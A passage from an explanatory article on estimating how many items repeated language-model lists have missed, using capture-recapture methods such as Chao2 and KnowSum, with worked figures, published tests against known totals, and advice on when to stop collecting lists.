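*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. It looks at places where one file of the proof uses part of another, and compares text searches for these uses with an index built from the compiled files, which it treats as complete. A search with 81.8% precision gave an estimate 1.22 times the true total, and one with 87.4% precision gave 1.14 times. This follows from the formula. If one list is complete, with *N* entries, and the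 other has *T* entries, *M* of them correct, the estimate is *N* × *T*/*M*, which is the true total divided by the second list's precision. The second list's recall doesn't affect the estimate, so both estimates were too high even though the searches had found only 16% and 45% of the uses.

Adding four different closed bookshops to each list would raise the estimate from 48 to 44 × 40 / 30, or about 59. Chao2 is even more sensitive, because it squares the number of items that appear once. Four errors that each appear in only one of the five lists would raise *Q*₁ from 8 to 12 and the estimated number of missing shops from 6.4 to 14.4.

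It is better to check the items that appear only once than to delete them all, because the estimate depends on the real items among them. Żatuchin's original program filtered out many single-word names that had occurred only once, including GoHighLevel, a real supplier of the software in question. With the filter removed and every candidate name reclassified, ten answers from Mistral Large contained 89.5% of the organisations found in 15 answers, down from 94.3%.

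An error that appears on several lists counts as a match, so it can make the lists look more complete as well as adding a false member.

### KnowSum and what models could still name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used Good and Turing's idea to estimate how many items a model could name but hadn't yet. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times.
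2. Discard answers that an outside database doesn't confirm.
3. Merge different names for the same thing.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use those counts to estimate how many new items further questions would bring.

The last step uses a smoothed version of the formula for Corbet's butterflies, which gives less weight to the higher counts to keep the result from varying widely.

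Li and colleagues asked nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They checked the theorems against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and the diseases against the Disease Ontology, a catalogue with 11,872 entries. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share | Diseases named | Estimated total | Share |
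|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but its estimated total was lower because the way its counts declined implied that it had fewer theorems left to name.

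Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, but this summarizes their figures loosely. Seven of the nine models named more than half of the theorems they were estimated to know, and five named more than half of the diseases. Most of the low shares come from other tasks, such as inventing possible uses for language models, where the typical share was about 23%.

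The estimated totals are also less certain than the researchers' checks suggest. The researchers hid between half and three-quarters of the answers, predicted how many new items the hidden part contained, and came close to the true numbers. This tests predictions for up to three times as many answers as were left visible, but the totals in the table are predictions for 100 times as many as the full sample. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that the range over which such predictions can be reliable for every possible distribution grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. The natural logarithm of 600,000, the number of theorem answers, is about 13, so a factor of 100 is probably far outside that range.

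KnowSum estimates how many items a model could name with more prompting of the same kind, which may be far fewer than exist. After 3,000 requests, it estimated that Qwen2.5-7B had no more diseases to name, yet the 763 diseases the model had named were only about 6% of the Disease Ontology.

### Tests against a known total

Most tests of these estimators on sets of known size used lists made by people. For *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) paid online workers to name items such as the 50 US states. The workers named New York and California far more often than other states, and many listed the members of the United Nations in alphabetical order. Workers who copied the same web page gave the same sequence of answers, so their lists resembled repeated lists from one model.

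One very long list among several short ones can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey, explains that this can happen when a single prolific contributor adds many items that nobody else names. A user who combines one long report from a search agent with four quick chatbot answers should expect the same problem. In *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, Luggen et al. (2019) used volunteers' edits to Wikidata, a public database, to estimate the size of categories such as volcanoes. The survey reports that such estimates reached the true number for five of eight categories.

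In *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery*, Qi, Qi and Wagh (2026) searched web pages for makers of semiconductor equipment in five rounds, using a model to extract names and Chao1 to estimate what share they had found. They planned to stop once this estimate stayed above a threshold such as 85%. It reached only 16.4%, and a check against 195 known companies put the true share at 9.7%. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the estimate also counted products, places and industry sectors. Their range for the total, 469 to 1,035, doesn't include their own estimate of 4,042. The test shows that the stopping rule avoided ending the search far too early, but not that the estimate was accurate.

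Nobody seems to have asked a current model for repeated lists of a set of known size and compared the estimated size with the true size. Chen and Fleming's patent experiment allows a rough calculation. If the first two prompts each found about the same share of a patent's components, their omissions were almost independent, and the formula would have put the total at 99% of the true number once the wrong items were removed. However, the model was given the whole patent, so it could have found every component, whereas a model listing bookshops from memory may be unable to name some of them.

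### Deciding when to stop

One option is to stop collecting lists once the estimated completeness passes a threshold, such as 95%, but with only a few lists the estimate can pass it by chance. Żatuchin points out that if exactly one item appears in only one list and none appears in exactly two, the usual version of Chao2 adds nothing to the total, even though the single item suggests that there may be more to find. This happened for 12 of the 50 questions with Sonar, the only model in the study that searched the web. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) warns that one-off errors can have the opposite effect. If every new list contains a few new mistakes, the estimated completeness may never reach the threshold.

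*Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) instead proposes stopping when every unseen item is probably rarer than a chosen frequency. As a rough guide, a shop that appears on 10% of a model's lists has a less than 5% chance of being absent from 29 lists in a row. But a shop that the model never names has a frequency of zero, so the user can meet this rule and still miss that shop, however many lists they collect.

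A user who asks an AI agent for this estimate should also ask for the counts behind it. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that had to use capture-recapture to estimate the number of unique documents in several sources. The agent named the method but only scaled up from samples of about 30 documents per source. It had downloaded digital fingerprints that would have identified the duplicates, but it never used them.

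Once the user has removed incorrect items, the most likely errors make the estimate of missing items too low. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but a low estimate is a weaker reason to stop. A low estimate is enough if the lists come from different kinds of sources, the latest lists added almost nothing, and another item wouldn't be worth the search. For example, someone choosing a bookshop to visit can stop after finding 46 of an estimated 48.

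A toy company that has to recall a dangerous product from every shop that stocked it needs its own delivery records. If it only has an estimate that two shops are missing, it doesn't know where to send the letters, and an estimate of zero may mean only that every list missed the same shops.
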